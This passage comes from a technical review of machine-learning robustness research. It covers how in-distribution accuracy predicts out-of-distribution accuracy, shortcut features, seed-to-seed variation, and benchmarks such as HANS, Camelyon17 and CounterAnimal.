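The argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the classifiers have learned. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses Δ, the line can disappear. Reversing a shortcut resembles this case, because it changes the data along a feature that the classifiers use. We should therefore expect a straight line when a shift has little to do with the features on which models differ. By 2025, researchers were questioning whether benchmarks with such lines can detect reliance on shortcuts at all.

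The mathematical model also predicts a weaker correlation between accuracy before and after a shift when the shift changes the shape of the clouds of data points. Adding equal noise in every direction does this when the clouds aren't round. Miller and colleagues tested the prediction by instead adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

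The hospital dataset Camelyon17 is a more worrying exception, because it resembles a real deployment. Models with about 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on a new hospital. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Strongly distorting the training images reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

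The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can also be curved when the mix of subgroups changes. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, typically with 90% majority examples and 10% minority examples, then tested them on an even split. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors, so the minority examples were outdoor cats and indoor dogs. OOD accuracy followed ID accuracy along a curve, and in controlled experiments, a stronger shortcut in the training data made the curve bend more.

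In some ranges, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. Suppose the majority makes up 90% of the ID data, and one model gets 90% of majority examples and 60% of minority examples right, while another gets 95% and 40%. The second model has higher ID accuracy (89.5% against 87%) but lower accuracy on the even split (67.5% against 75%). A developer who relied on ID accuracy would pick the model that depends more on the shortcut.

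Accuracy on the line is still a useful check on claims about robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, found that larger models lose less accuracy. But in one family of models, size had a correlation of −0.358 with the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy does not predict. Size made these models more accurate in general, but no more robust than their ID accuracy would predict.

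### More shifts, less agreement

Miller and colleagues drew their shifts from a fairly small number of datasets. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used many more in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took networks of nine designs pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies on new tasks, and compared accuracies on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets.

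OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy for only some of the pairs. Models trained on sketches and tested on photographs had almost identical ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies. For models trained on infographics and tested on quick drawings, OOD accuracy stayed close to zero regardless of ID accuracy. For two locations in a set of wildlife photographs, the two accuracies had no visible relationship. Wenzel and colleagues never saw higher ID accuracy systematically go with lower OOD accuracy, so they recommend improving ID accuracy as the default way to improve robustness. Their finding is compatible with the curves that Liang and colleagues found, because a minority group can lose accuracy while overall OOD accuracy rises.

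The ranking of designs looked largely random from one dataset pair to the next, which is evidence against a general trait of robustness. Wenzel and colleagues also use this finding to reject the explanation that the vertical lines appear because the ID test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If that were the reason, the same designs should have done best on every dataset. Averaged over all pairs, however, the design with the lowest ID error (10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error (36.4%), and the design with the highest ID error (14.5%) had the highest OOD error (44.3%), as we would expect from general skill.

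They then looked for measurements that predict OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does. For each pair, they fitted a line and correlated each model's distance above or below it with other scores. Accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to adversarial examples both predicted OOD accuracy well before adjusting for ID accuracy, but added little afterward. Accuracy on corrupted images was more informative for models trained on artificial images and tested on real ones than for the reverse.

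Accuracy on other real OOD datasets did add substantial information, and it was the best predictor. For a model trained on photographs, for example, accuracy on paintings and cartoons would predict accuracy on sketches of the same objects better than accuracy on more photographs would. This is the best evidence in these surveys that robustness to one shift can carry over to another. But the datasets in each comparison shared a task and a set of labels, and robustness to the usual ImageNet shifts predicted robustness after fine-tuning on a new task no better than plain ImageNet accuracy did.

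### New features and changed correlations

Robustness to one shift may carry over poorly to another because shifts differ in kind. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only the training data or only the test data, such as pencil strokes when all the training images were photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels in each, such as the colors in Colored MNIST. Researchers still use this distinction, for instance in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

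To measure the shifts, Ye and colleagues consider features z that don't determine the correct label y. Let p describe how common each feature is in training and q how common it is at test. S is the set of features that occur in only one dataset, and T is the set that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common in both datasets, and color indicates the right label 90% of the time in training but 10% at test. Both colors appear in both datasets, so diversity shift is 0. For each color, the probabilities of the two labels change by 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6. Multiplying this by the square root, which is 0.5, gives 0.8 per color. Adding the results for both colors and halving the total gives a correlation shift of 0.8.

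Because real images don't come with a list of their features, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which of two datasets an image came from, then estimate both shifts from the features it learns. Most benchmarks contained mainly one kind of shift. ImageNetV2 had a noticeable correlation shift, although people can hardly tell its images from those in ImageNet. A natural shift can thus change the link between a feature and a label without anyone intending or noticing it.

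The researchers then compared ordinary training with 15 methods for improving OOD accuracy, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if it beat ordinary training by more than the margin of error, −1 if it did worse by more than that, and 0 otherwise.

No method had a positive total on both kinds of shift. The three with positive totals on diversity shift (RSC, MMD and SagNet) had negative totals on correlation shift, and the two with positive totals on correlation shift (VREx and GroupDRO) had negative totals on diversity shift. Across all 15 methods, the correlation between the two totals is about −0.1.

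Many of the differences were small, so this doesn't establish a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. On one dataset with diversity shift, RSC reached 82.8% and ordinary training 81.5%. VREx's advantage came entirely from Colored MNIST, where it scored 56.3% and ordinary training 29.9%. On two correlation-shift datasets that were more realistic, no method did much better than ordinary training. For Colored MNIST and one of the other datasets, Ye and colleagues also used data from the test distribution to choose between versions of each model, which a developer facing an unknown shift couldn't do. The safer conclusion is that a method's success on one kind of shift gave little reason to expect success on the other.

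*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found similar inconsistency with 19 methods and more than 85,000 models. The study controlled two attributes of each image, such as shape and color. In one setting, the attributes were correlated during training but not at test. In another, some values were rare in training, and in a third, some values were missing from training.

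When attributes were correlated, generating new training images with one attribute changed, for instance by recoloring a shape, worked best because it breaks the correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet was best when some attribute values were rare in the training data and among the best when they were missing, although it wasn't the best method on tissue images from new hospitals. Randomly changing the colors of training images was essential on two sets of simple rendered objects but harmful on the tissue images.

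Results even depended on which attribute was the label. On images of simple colored shapes, every method generalized perfectly when the task was to name the color and some shapes were new, but not all succeeded when the task was to name the shape and some colors were new. Both tasks used the same kind of images, so calling a method "robust" on them means little without specifying the task and the attribute that changed.

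### Identical training, different random seeds

The models in these surveys differ in design, size and training data, all of which affect general skill. A cleaner comparison uses models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values and the order of its training examples. These models have nearly the same ID accuracy, so if two of them behave differently under a shift, a difference in general skill is unlikely to be the reason. If results on one stress test predict results on another among these models, both tests must depend on something more specific than general skill.

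D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, applied this design to image, medical and language models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. By contrast, when a model can get the best score on that data only by using a shortcut, we would expect every training run to adopt the shortcut.

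Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. None of the correlations between scores on different corruptions was clearly distinguishable from zero. Greater scale improved average robustness but did not eliminate the differences between copies. Thirty copies of a larger model, pretrained on about 300 million images, varied less on pixelated images, but their scores on images with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

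Natural shifts produced smaller differences. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, the 50 copies had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Still, a spread that large would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time if errors had fallen at random among the models. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on a camera type that was absent from training than on familiar data, even after D'Amour and colleagues allowed for the smaller number of test images. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probability estimates for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the new type.

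The same design can reveal when a language model relies on a particular shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the training examples. On MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

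The copies were then tested on HANS, which is designed to expose certain shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, in any order. This gives the right answer when the second sentence does follow from the first, and the copies scored between 93% and 98% on such cases. When the words overlapped but the second sentence didn't follow, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks down these harder cases, where the correct answer is always "no" and guessing would give 50%.

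| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
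| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A copy that scores 0% when subject and object are swapped is consistently giving the shortcut's answer rather than guessing, much as the network trained on Colored MNIST followed color. Other copies with nearly the same score on MNLI got most of these cases right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved only that a bad solution can exist among the nearly optimal ones. Here, ordinary training found better or worse solutions depending on the seed.

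Later work suggests that the copies differ in more than their test scores. Researchers sometimes picture a network's error as the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of all the parameters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that grouping the 100 copies by their basin in this landscape gives essentially the same two groups as separating those that did relatively well on the word-overlap cases from those that failed.

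D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and varied the seed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. The 100 models again scored nearly the same on MNLI, and their HANS scores had a correlation of just 0.07 with their MNLI scores. Accuracy on sentences with spelling errors was easier to predict, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on two versions of the test.

The low correlation with MNLI is weaker evidence than it looks, because tiny differences in ID accuracy between seeds are mostly noise, which has no predictive value. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows this with 1,000 copies of BERT fine-tuned on another language task. The 15% of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

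The correlations between stress tests are more informative because the scores on those tests do vary. Most of these correlations were weak. HANS's correlations with the other stress tests were all between −0.1 and 0.2, and its correlation with another test of word overlap was only 0.2. The high correlations were mainly between tests of the same weakness, such as 0.8 between the two versions of the spelling test. A model that avoids one shortcut may therefore still rely on others.

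### What general skill leaves over

Near-perfect lines are compatible with widely scattered seeds because R² depends on how varied the models are. Suppose general skill predicts each model's OOD accuracy to within a standard deviation of 1 point. If the sample runs from crude models to excellent ones, so that the predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 225/226, or 0.996. If a researcher keeps only models of similar skill, whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of half a point, R² falls to 0.2, even though the scatter around the line is unchanged.

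This accounts for small differences between seeds, such as those on ObjectNet, but not for ranges of 0% to 66% on reversed sentences or 50% to 95% at a new hospital. How much of the variation general skill explains therefore depends on the shift. When the new data closely reproduce the old, less than 1% is left unexplained. On Camelyon17 and HANS, models of equal skill can differ by almost the whole range between failure and success.

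A large remainder could still reflect a second general trait, separate from skill, that makes some models robust to many shifts. A partial correlation can test for this, because it measures the relationship between two OOD tests, A and B, after removing what ID accuracy predicts about each. If r(A,B) is the ordinary correlation between the tests, the partial correlation is

[r(A,B) − r(A,ID) r(B,ID)] / √{[1 − r(A,ID)²][1 − r(B,ID)²]}.

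Suppose both tests have a correlation of 0.9 with ID accuracy. Even if their correlation with each other is 0.81, the partial correlation controlling for ID accuracy is zero, so general skill explains all the agreement. The partial correlation rises to 0.47 if the tests have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, which means they share something besides general skill.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies this method to language models trained on MNLI and a similar dataset. It finds no clear pattern in the partial correlations, and the same two tests can correlate positively in one model and negatively in another. These correlations compare checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, so they don't show how separate models would rank. But they agree with the weak correlations D'Amour and colleagues found between their stress tests. The main exception is Wenzel and colleagues'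 finding that accuracy on several real OOD datasets helps predict accuracy on another for the same task.

None of these researchers measured goal misgeneralization in the models they compared. The word-overlap cases in HANS come closest to such a test, because the intended rule and the shortcut require different answers there, just as two goals can require different actions in the same situation. But a network that labels pairs of sentences takes no actions toward an outcome. The results undermine one reason for expecting a link, the idea that robustness is a single general trait, but they can't establish whether models with higher robustness scores are more likely to learn the intended goal.

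## Whether robustness benchmarks detect reliance on the wrong feature

Many popular robustness benchmarks can't show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut feature, because the shortcut still gives mostly right answers on their test data. Such a benchmark can rank a classifier that uses the shortcut above one that doesn't. When researchers look more closely at the data in these benchmarks, or build new ones around a particular shortcut, they find failures that don't show up in the overall scores.

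### Shortcut features and proxy goals

Relying on a shortcut is the closest thing in classification to pursuing a proxy goal. In both cases, two rules give similar results in training, the system learns the unintended one, and the mistake becomes visible only where the rules disagree. A photograph of a cow on a beach can expose a classifier that detects grass instead of cows, just as moving the coin can expose an agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. If a test includes no such cases, a system can pass it with either rule.

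A classifier that relies on a shortcut differs from an agent that pursues the wrong goal in several ways. In the coin game, the coin was always at the end of the level in training, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. A classifier's shortcut often predicts the training labels better than the intended feature does, as color did in Colored MNIST, and ordinary training then favors the shortcut. A classifier can also combine many features and rely on a shortcut only a little, whereas an agent usually has to head for one place or another. Finally, an agent can competently pursue the wrong outcome for hundreds of steps, while a classifier's mistake is a single wrong label.

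Using a feature that doesn't cause the label isn't always a mistake. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting an illness from its symptoms. Symptoms are effects of the illness, but a classifier that ignored them would lose important information. A feature is the wrong one to use if its link to the label doesn't hold where people use the classifier. A proxy goal is instead wrong because the designers wanted something else.

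### When a benchmark rewards a shortcut

Suppose a stable feature gives the right answer 80% of the time, in training and everywhere else. A shortcut gives the right answer 90% of the time in training. One classifier uses only the stable feature and another uses only the shortcut.

If the shortcut is still right 85% of the time on the test data, the classifier that uses it scores 85% and the other classifier scores 80%. The shortcut classifier has lost 5 points since training but still ranks first, so a developer who trusts the benchmark will choose it. If the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, the shortcut classifier scores 10% and the benchmark exposes its reliance on the shortcut. The ranking changes when the shortcut's test accuracy falls below 80%.

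A classifier that combines features is harder to expose. Suppose there is a second stable feature, also right 80% of the time, and the three features make their errors independently. The best rule on the training data is then a majority vote. Both stable features are right in 64% of cases and they disagree in 32%, which leaves the shortcut to decide. If the shortcut is right with probability s, the accuracy of the vote is

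0.64 + 0.32s.

A classifier that ignores the shortcut and guesses whenever the stable features disagree gets 80%.

| Classifier | Training (s = 90%) | Shortcut mostly holds (s = 85%) | Shortcut reverses (s = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only stable features | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Uses only the shortcut | 90.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Takes a majority vote | 92.8% | 91.2% | 67.2% |

The vote beats the classifier that ignores the shortcut whenever s is above 50%. So a benchmark that merely weakens the shortcut can expose a classifier that relies only on it, but a benchmark must reverse the shortcut to penalize a classifier that uses it as a tiebreaker.

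Machlanski and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated a quantity y from a causal feature x and several other features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

Here s controls the link between y and the other features, and it was 1 in training. A model using all the features beat a model using only x when s was also 1 at test, but lost to it when s was −1. Machlanski and colleagues use this to explain a 2024 result that seems to count against causal theory. Nastl and Hardt had found that models using every available feature consistently beat models restricted to causal ones on real tasks, such as predicting income or voting. But in the datasets with the largest gaps, many of the non-causal features barely changed their relationship to the answer between training and test, while several features classed as causal changed a lot, so these tests were unlikely to make the unrestricted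 models fail.

Colored MNIST reverses its shortcut in the test data, and models trained in the ordinary way still do poorly on it. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ordinary training scored 27.2% on the reversed data. The best method tested scored 45.2%, which is still worse than guessing.

More varied training data helps only if it includes the right kind of variation. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) describes adding another training set to Colored MNIST. When the added set linked color to the label in the same direction as before but less reliably, models still did far worse on data with the link reversed than on the rest. Most of that gap disappeared when the added set had the reversed link.

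### Why a test of shortcuts should break the line

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition. Outside the training distribution, the shortcut's correlation with the label must either reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to noise. A benchmark that meets the conditions should not show accuracy on the line.

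The 80/90 example shows why. Suppose each model follows the shortcut in a share w of cases and the single stable feature in the rest. Its ID accuracy is 0.8 + 0.1w. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time at test, OOD accuracy is 0.8 + 0.05w, so it rises by half a point for each additional point of ID accuracy. If the shortcut is right 10% of the time, OOD accuracy is 0.8 − 0.7w, so it falls by seven points for each additional point of ID accuracy. Real models also differ in general skill, which raises both accuracies and counteracts this negative relationship, so a comparison of many models could produce a scatter of points instead of a clear downward line.

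Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these datasets misspecified for testing robustness to shortcuts. The audit drew on WILDS and DomainBed, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). DomainBed is another widely used collection, with tasks such as recognizing objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Only a few datasets passed. To find more, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for unplanned events that changed correlations in the world, such as a pandemic.

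*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It describes Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA (a set of celebrity photographs) as having simple shortcuts that shift strongly, and the shifts in DomainBed as subtle and spread over many features.

Stanford HAI describes a medical classifier trained to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A classifier that looks for the tube would miss untreated patients, who most need it to work. X-rays from a new hospital would be a natural shift, but if most of that hospital's positive images also came from treated patients, the classifier would still score well by detecting the tube.

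A linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy is not conclusive evidence that shortcuts still work on the test data. The argument above assumed that the models differ in how much they use the shortcut. Suppose instead that every model follows the shortcut half the time, and that they differ only in k, how often they are right when using the stable feature. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, ID accuracy is 0.5k + 0.45 and OOD accuracy is 0.5k + 0.05. The points form a perfect line, 40 points below where they would be without a shift. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a test detects shortcuts either, since Miller and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to images removed most of the linear relationship.

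Methods that try to estimate a model's OOD accuracy before anyone has labeled the new data also fail when shortcuts are strong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail on datasets where attributes and categories have a strong spurious correlation. In its tests on single categories of objects, without such correlations, five methods ranked performance fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

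### Failures hidden inside an average

Even when accuracy on a shifted benchmark clearly rises with ID accuracy, the benchmark may contain many examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Suppose model A has lower ID accuracy than model B, and both classify 100 new images. On 70 of the images, A gets 49 right and B gets 42. On the other 30, A gets 12 right and B gets 27. B gets more right overall, 69 to 61, although it is less accurate on the group of 70.

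Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. For each benchmark, they trained 710 to 4,200 models, which varied in design, pretraining and training settings, and recorded which test examples each model got right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy.

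Trying every subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − sum of the weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly. A subset with a negative correlation may not exist, particularly if the models don't use a shortcut that fails on the new data.

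For each test set, the table gives the correlation on the whole set and the largest subset for which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Correlation on the whole set | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) |
| Online comments, classified as toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) |
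| Camelyon17 tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) |
| Camelyon17 tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) |

The subset clearly exceeds half of the test set only for the X-rays. For the online comments, the next subset size tested after 25,000 was 50,000, where the correlation was strongly positive, so the true limit could be above or below half. For the sketches, the effect is almost absent. So an average hides much more in some benchmarks than in others.

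For Camelyon17, the high correlations on the whole test sets seem to conflict with the wide scatter that Miller and colleagues found. Including very weak models can inflate a correlation, which probably explains some of the difference. At hospital 5, the rank correlation, which gives extreme models less influence, was only 0.48.

The selected examples aren't just the ones that look least like the training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also picked the images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, placed farthest from the training images. On those images, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy often still had a positive correlation. Selecting images by how unusual they look therefore often failed to find the examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse.

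### Whether the search creates the effect

A search for images on which stronger models do worse will tend to find some. With only two models, it could always succeed by selecting the images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. This is harder with thousands of models, but the search can still pick images that show the pattern only by chance in the particular models used.

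The main safeguard is to select the examples with one group of models and measure the correlation on another. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final measurement. The negative correlations persisted in the final 20%, so they weren't specific to the models used in the search. For the X-rays, they persisted even when the two groups had entirely different network designs, although their strength changed. Random subsets mostly kept the positive correlation of the whole test set.

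OODSelect might just select images that no model can classify reliably, such as blurred or mislabeled ones. To check this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked at the examples that the most models got wrong. On small sets of these, the correlation was usually near zero, because strong and weak models both failed. At hospital 5, though, it reached −0.51 on the 500 hardest images, so the method separates shortcuts from general difficulty less clearly there.

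The check for outliers also weakens the Hospital 5 result. On the subset of 60,000 images, the ordinary correlation was −0.62 but the rank correlation was +0.28, and at most other subset sizes the rank correlation was near zero or positive. A few unusual models probably account for much of the negative result. The X-ray result holds up much better. On 50,000 of the images, 70% of the test set, the ordinary correlation was −0.83 and the rank correlation was −0.87.

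The subsets are also somewhat coherent. Independent searches for subsets of different sizes selected the same examples more often than expected by chance. In the X-ray data, 68% of the selected images had a label for certain conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what the selected ordinary photographs had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

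None of these checks rules out a difference in labeling, and the X-ray datasets come from institutions with different annotation guidelines. If the new hospital labeled borderline cases differently, the models that had best learned the old convention could do worst on those cases without using any shortcut. The negative correlation would still be a real failure to generalize, but the change in labeling would have caused it.

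There is also a more basic disagreement about what the subsets mean. As Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, someone could argue that a correlation isn't spurious if it helps on average in new data. That position is reasonable for a developer whose users resemble the whole test set. But the average benefit doesn't help the patients in the subset, or a developer whose next set of users may come mostly from that subset.

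The failures seem specific to models trained on particular data. Vision-language models like CLIP, which hadn't been trained specifically on these tasks, showed positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets of images may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

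### Noisy labels

Ordinary labeling errors can make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST with different shares of wrong labels until the networks fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones. At low levels of label noise, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. At higher levels, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

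They repeated the experiment with satellite images, training more than 400 models on a dataset that links the type of object to the region of the world and testing them on the original WILDS images, which lack the added link. When the training labels were noisy and the models fit them perfectly, ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorized the wrong labels. So ID and OOD accuracy can be positively correlated even when the training data contains a shortcut, and how the models were trained can matter as much as the choice of test data.

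The proposed explanation is that a network can memorize a mislabeled example only by using details that have nothing to do with the correct answer. Each such detail, or nuisance feature, gives a later shift another way to cause errors. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the classifier uses n nuisance features with weights of size between τ and M. The shift changes each of these features by a random amount with spread σ, and on average it pushes against the classifier with strength γ. If C is the highest total that any example gets, and C is at most τγn, the chance that the shift turns a "yes" into a "no" is at least

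1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²).

When τ, M and σ all equal 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, this minimum is 12% for 25 nuisance features, 89% for 50 and 99.97% for 100. Many nuisance features that are harmless individually can together make a classifier fail almost every time.

More training data doesn't necessarily help, because a constant error rate produces more mislabeled examples in a larger dataset. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, enlarging the dataset raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. More data did help on one version of Colored MNIST, where *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports that an ordinarily trained model trailed one given gray digits by 13 points with 500 training examples but by only 3 points with 2,000.

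Wrong labels are faulty feedback, so a failure that depends on them falls outside the definition of goal misgeneralization. But developers often don't know how many of their labels are wrong, and a model that has memorized the errors can still score very well on a test with the same kinds of errors.

### Whether shortcut benchmarks agree

Benchmarks designed to expose shortcuts also often disagree with one another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods, using worst-group accuracy. This is accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst, such as land birds on backgrounds of water. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a benchmark of objects in varied contexts, and scores on the two were negatively correlated across methods. Even Waterbirds and CelebA,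 two of the most popular shortcut benchmarks, had only a mild positive correlation.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful shortcut benchmark. Models trained with ordinary methods should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty should rank methods similarly.

To measure that difficulty, they train the same network in two ways. One version gets ordinary training. The other gives more weight to examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. They then compare the probability that each version assigns to the correct labels in the worst group:

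K = log(probability from the reweighted version / probability from the ordinary version).

A high K means avoiding the shortcut greatly improves predictions for the worst group. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for Colored MNIST. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds in place of water and land, and its K was also 1.32. For NICO++, K was −0.47, so discouraging the shortcut made predictions for the worst group slightly worse.

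This explains part of the disagreement. Shortcuts don't seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++, so a method that avoids them well has no particular advantage there. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, failed all three requirements. Models trained in the ordinary way did almost equally well on all its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. The language benchmark MultiNLI met the first two requirements but not the third.

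K depends on labels for each example's group, so it is less reliable when those labels are poor. Bell and colleagues advise developers to estimate K for their own data and choose a method that does well on benchmarks with a similar K. This works only if developers already know which shortcut to worry about.

Some evidence suggests that learning to resist one shortcut can help models resist others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models on varying numbers of shortcut examples and testing them on types of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning. More shortcut examples raised accuracy on the new types but lowered it on ordinary questions, possibly because shortcuts had been helping the models answer those.

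### CounterAnimal

CLIP models do unusually well on the natural shifts that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that this success is misleading because those test sets target the shortcuts of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on a much larger collection of images and captions and may rely on different shortcuts, so they built a test called CounterAnimal to check whether it does.

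The researchers collected animal photographs from the wildlife-sighting site iNaturalist, removed unclear images and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) on the photographs and kept the kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the hard group. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

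The CLIP model got 67.1% of the easy photographs right and 37.0% of the hard ones when choosing from 1,000 possible labels. It recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the easy and hard groups, even though CLIP models perform best on the usual natural shifts.

That comparison is lopsided, because Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the photographs. Any model will look bad on images selected for its own errors, and when the best and worst backgrounds are picked from a limited number of photographs, some of the gap between them is chance. They answer that other CLIP models lose accuracy too. The three other ViT-B/32 models, trained on different data, lost between 22 and 24 points, compared with 30 for the model used in the selection. So the selection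 seems to explain some of the drop, but not all of it. The comparison doesn't show which family relies more on shortcuts in general, since a test built around the errors of an ImageNet model might well reverse the ranking again.

A more damaging objection is that the background may not cause most of the errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested a slightly different CLIP model, ViT-B/16. They hid one region of each image at a time and measured how much the match with the predicted label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the regions that mattered most lay outside the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors occurred in 6.23% of the easy photographs and 7.26% of the hard ones, so they account for only about 1 point of the 14.5-point gap. In most errors, the model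 confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The two groups also differed in viewpoint, scale and pose.

This method could miss some of the background's influence. A model's classification of a spotted cat may depend mainly on the animal, while the background still determines which of two barely distinguishable species it predicts. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet categories into 20 kinds of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss for some categories and more than 50 points for others. The edited images may be harder to recognize for other reasons, but the experiment comes closer than CounterAnimal to changing only the background.

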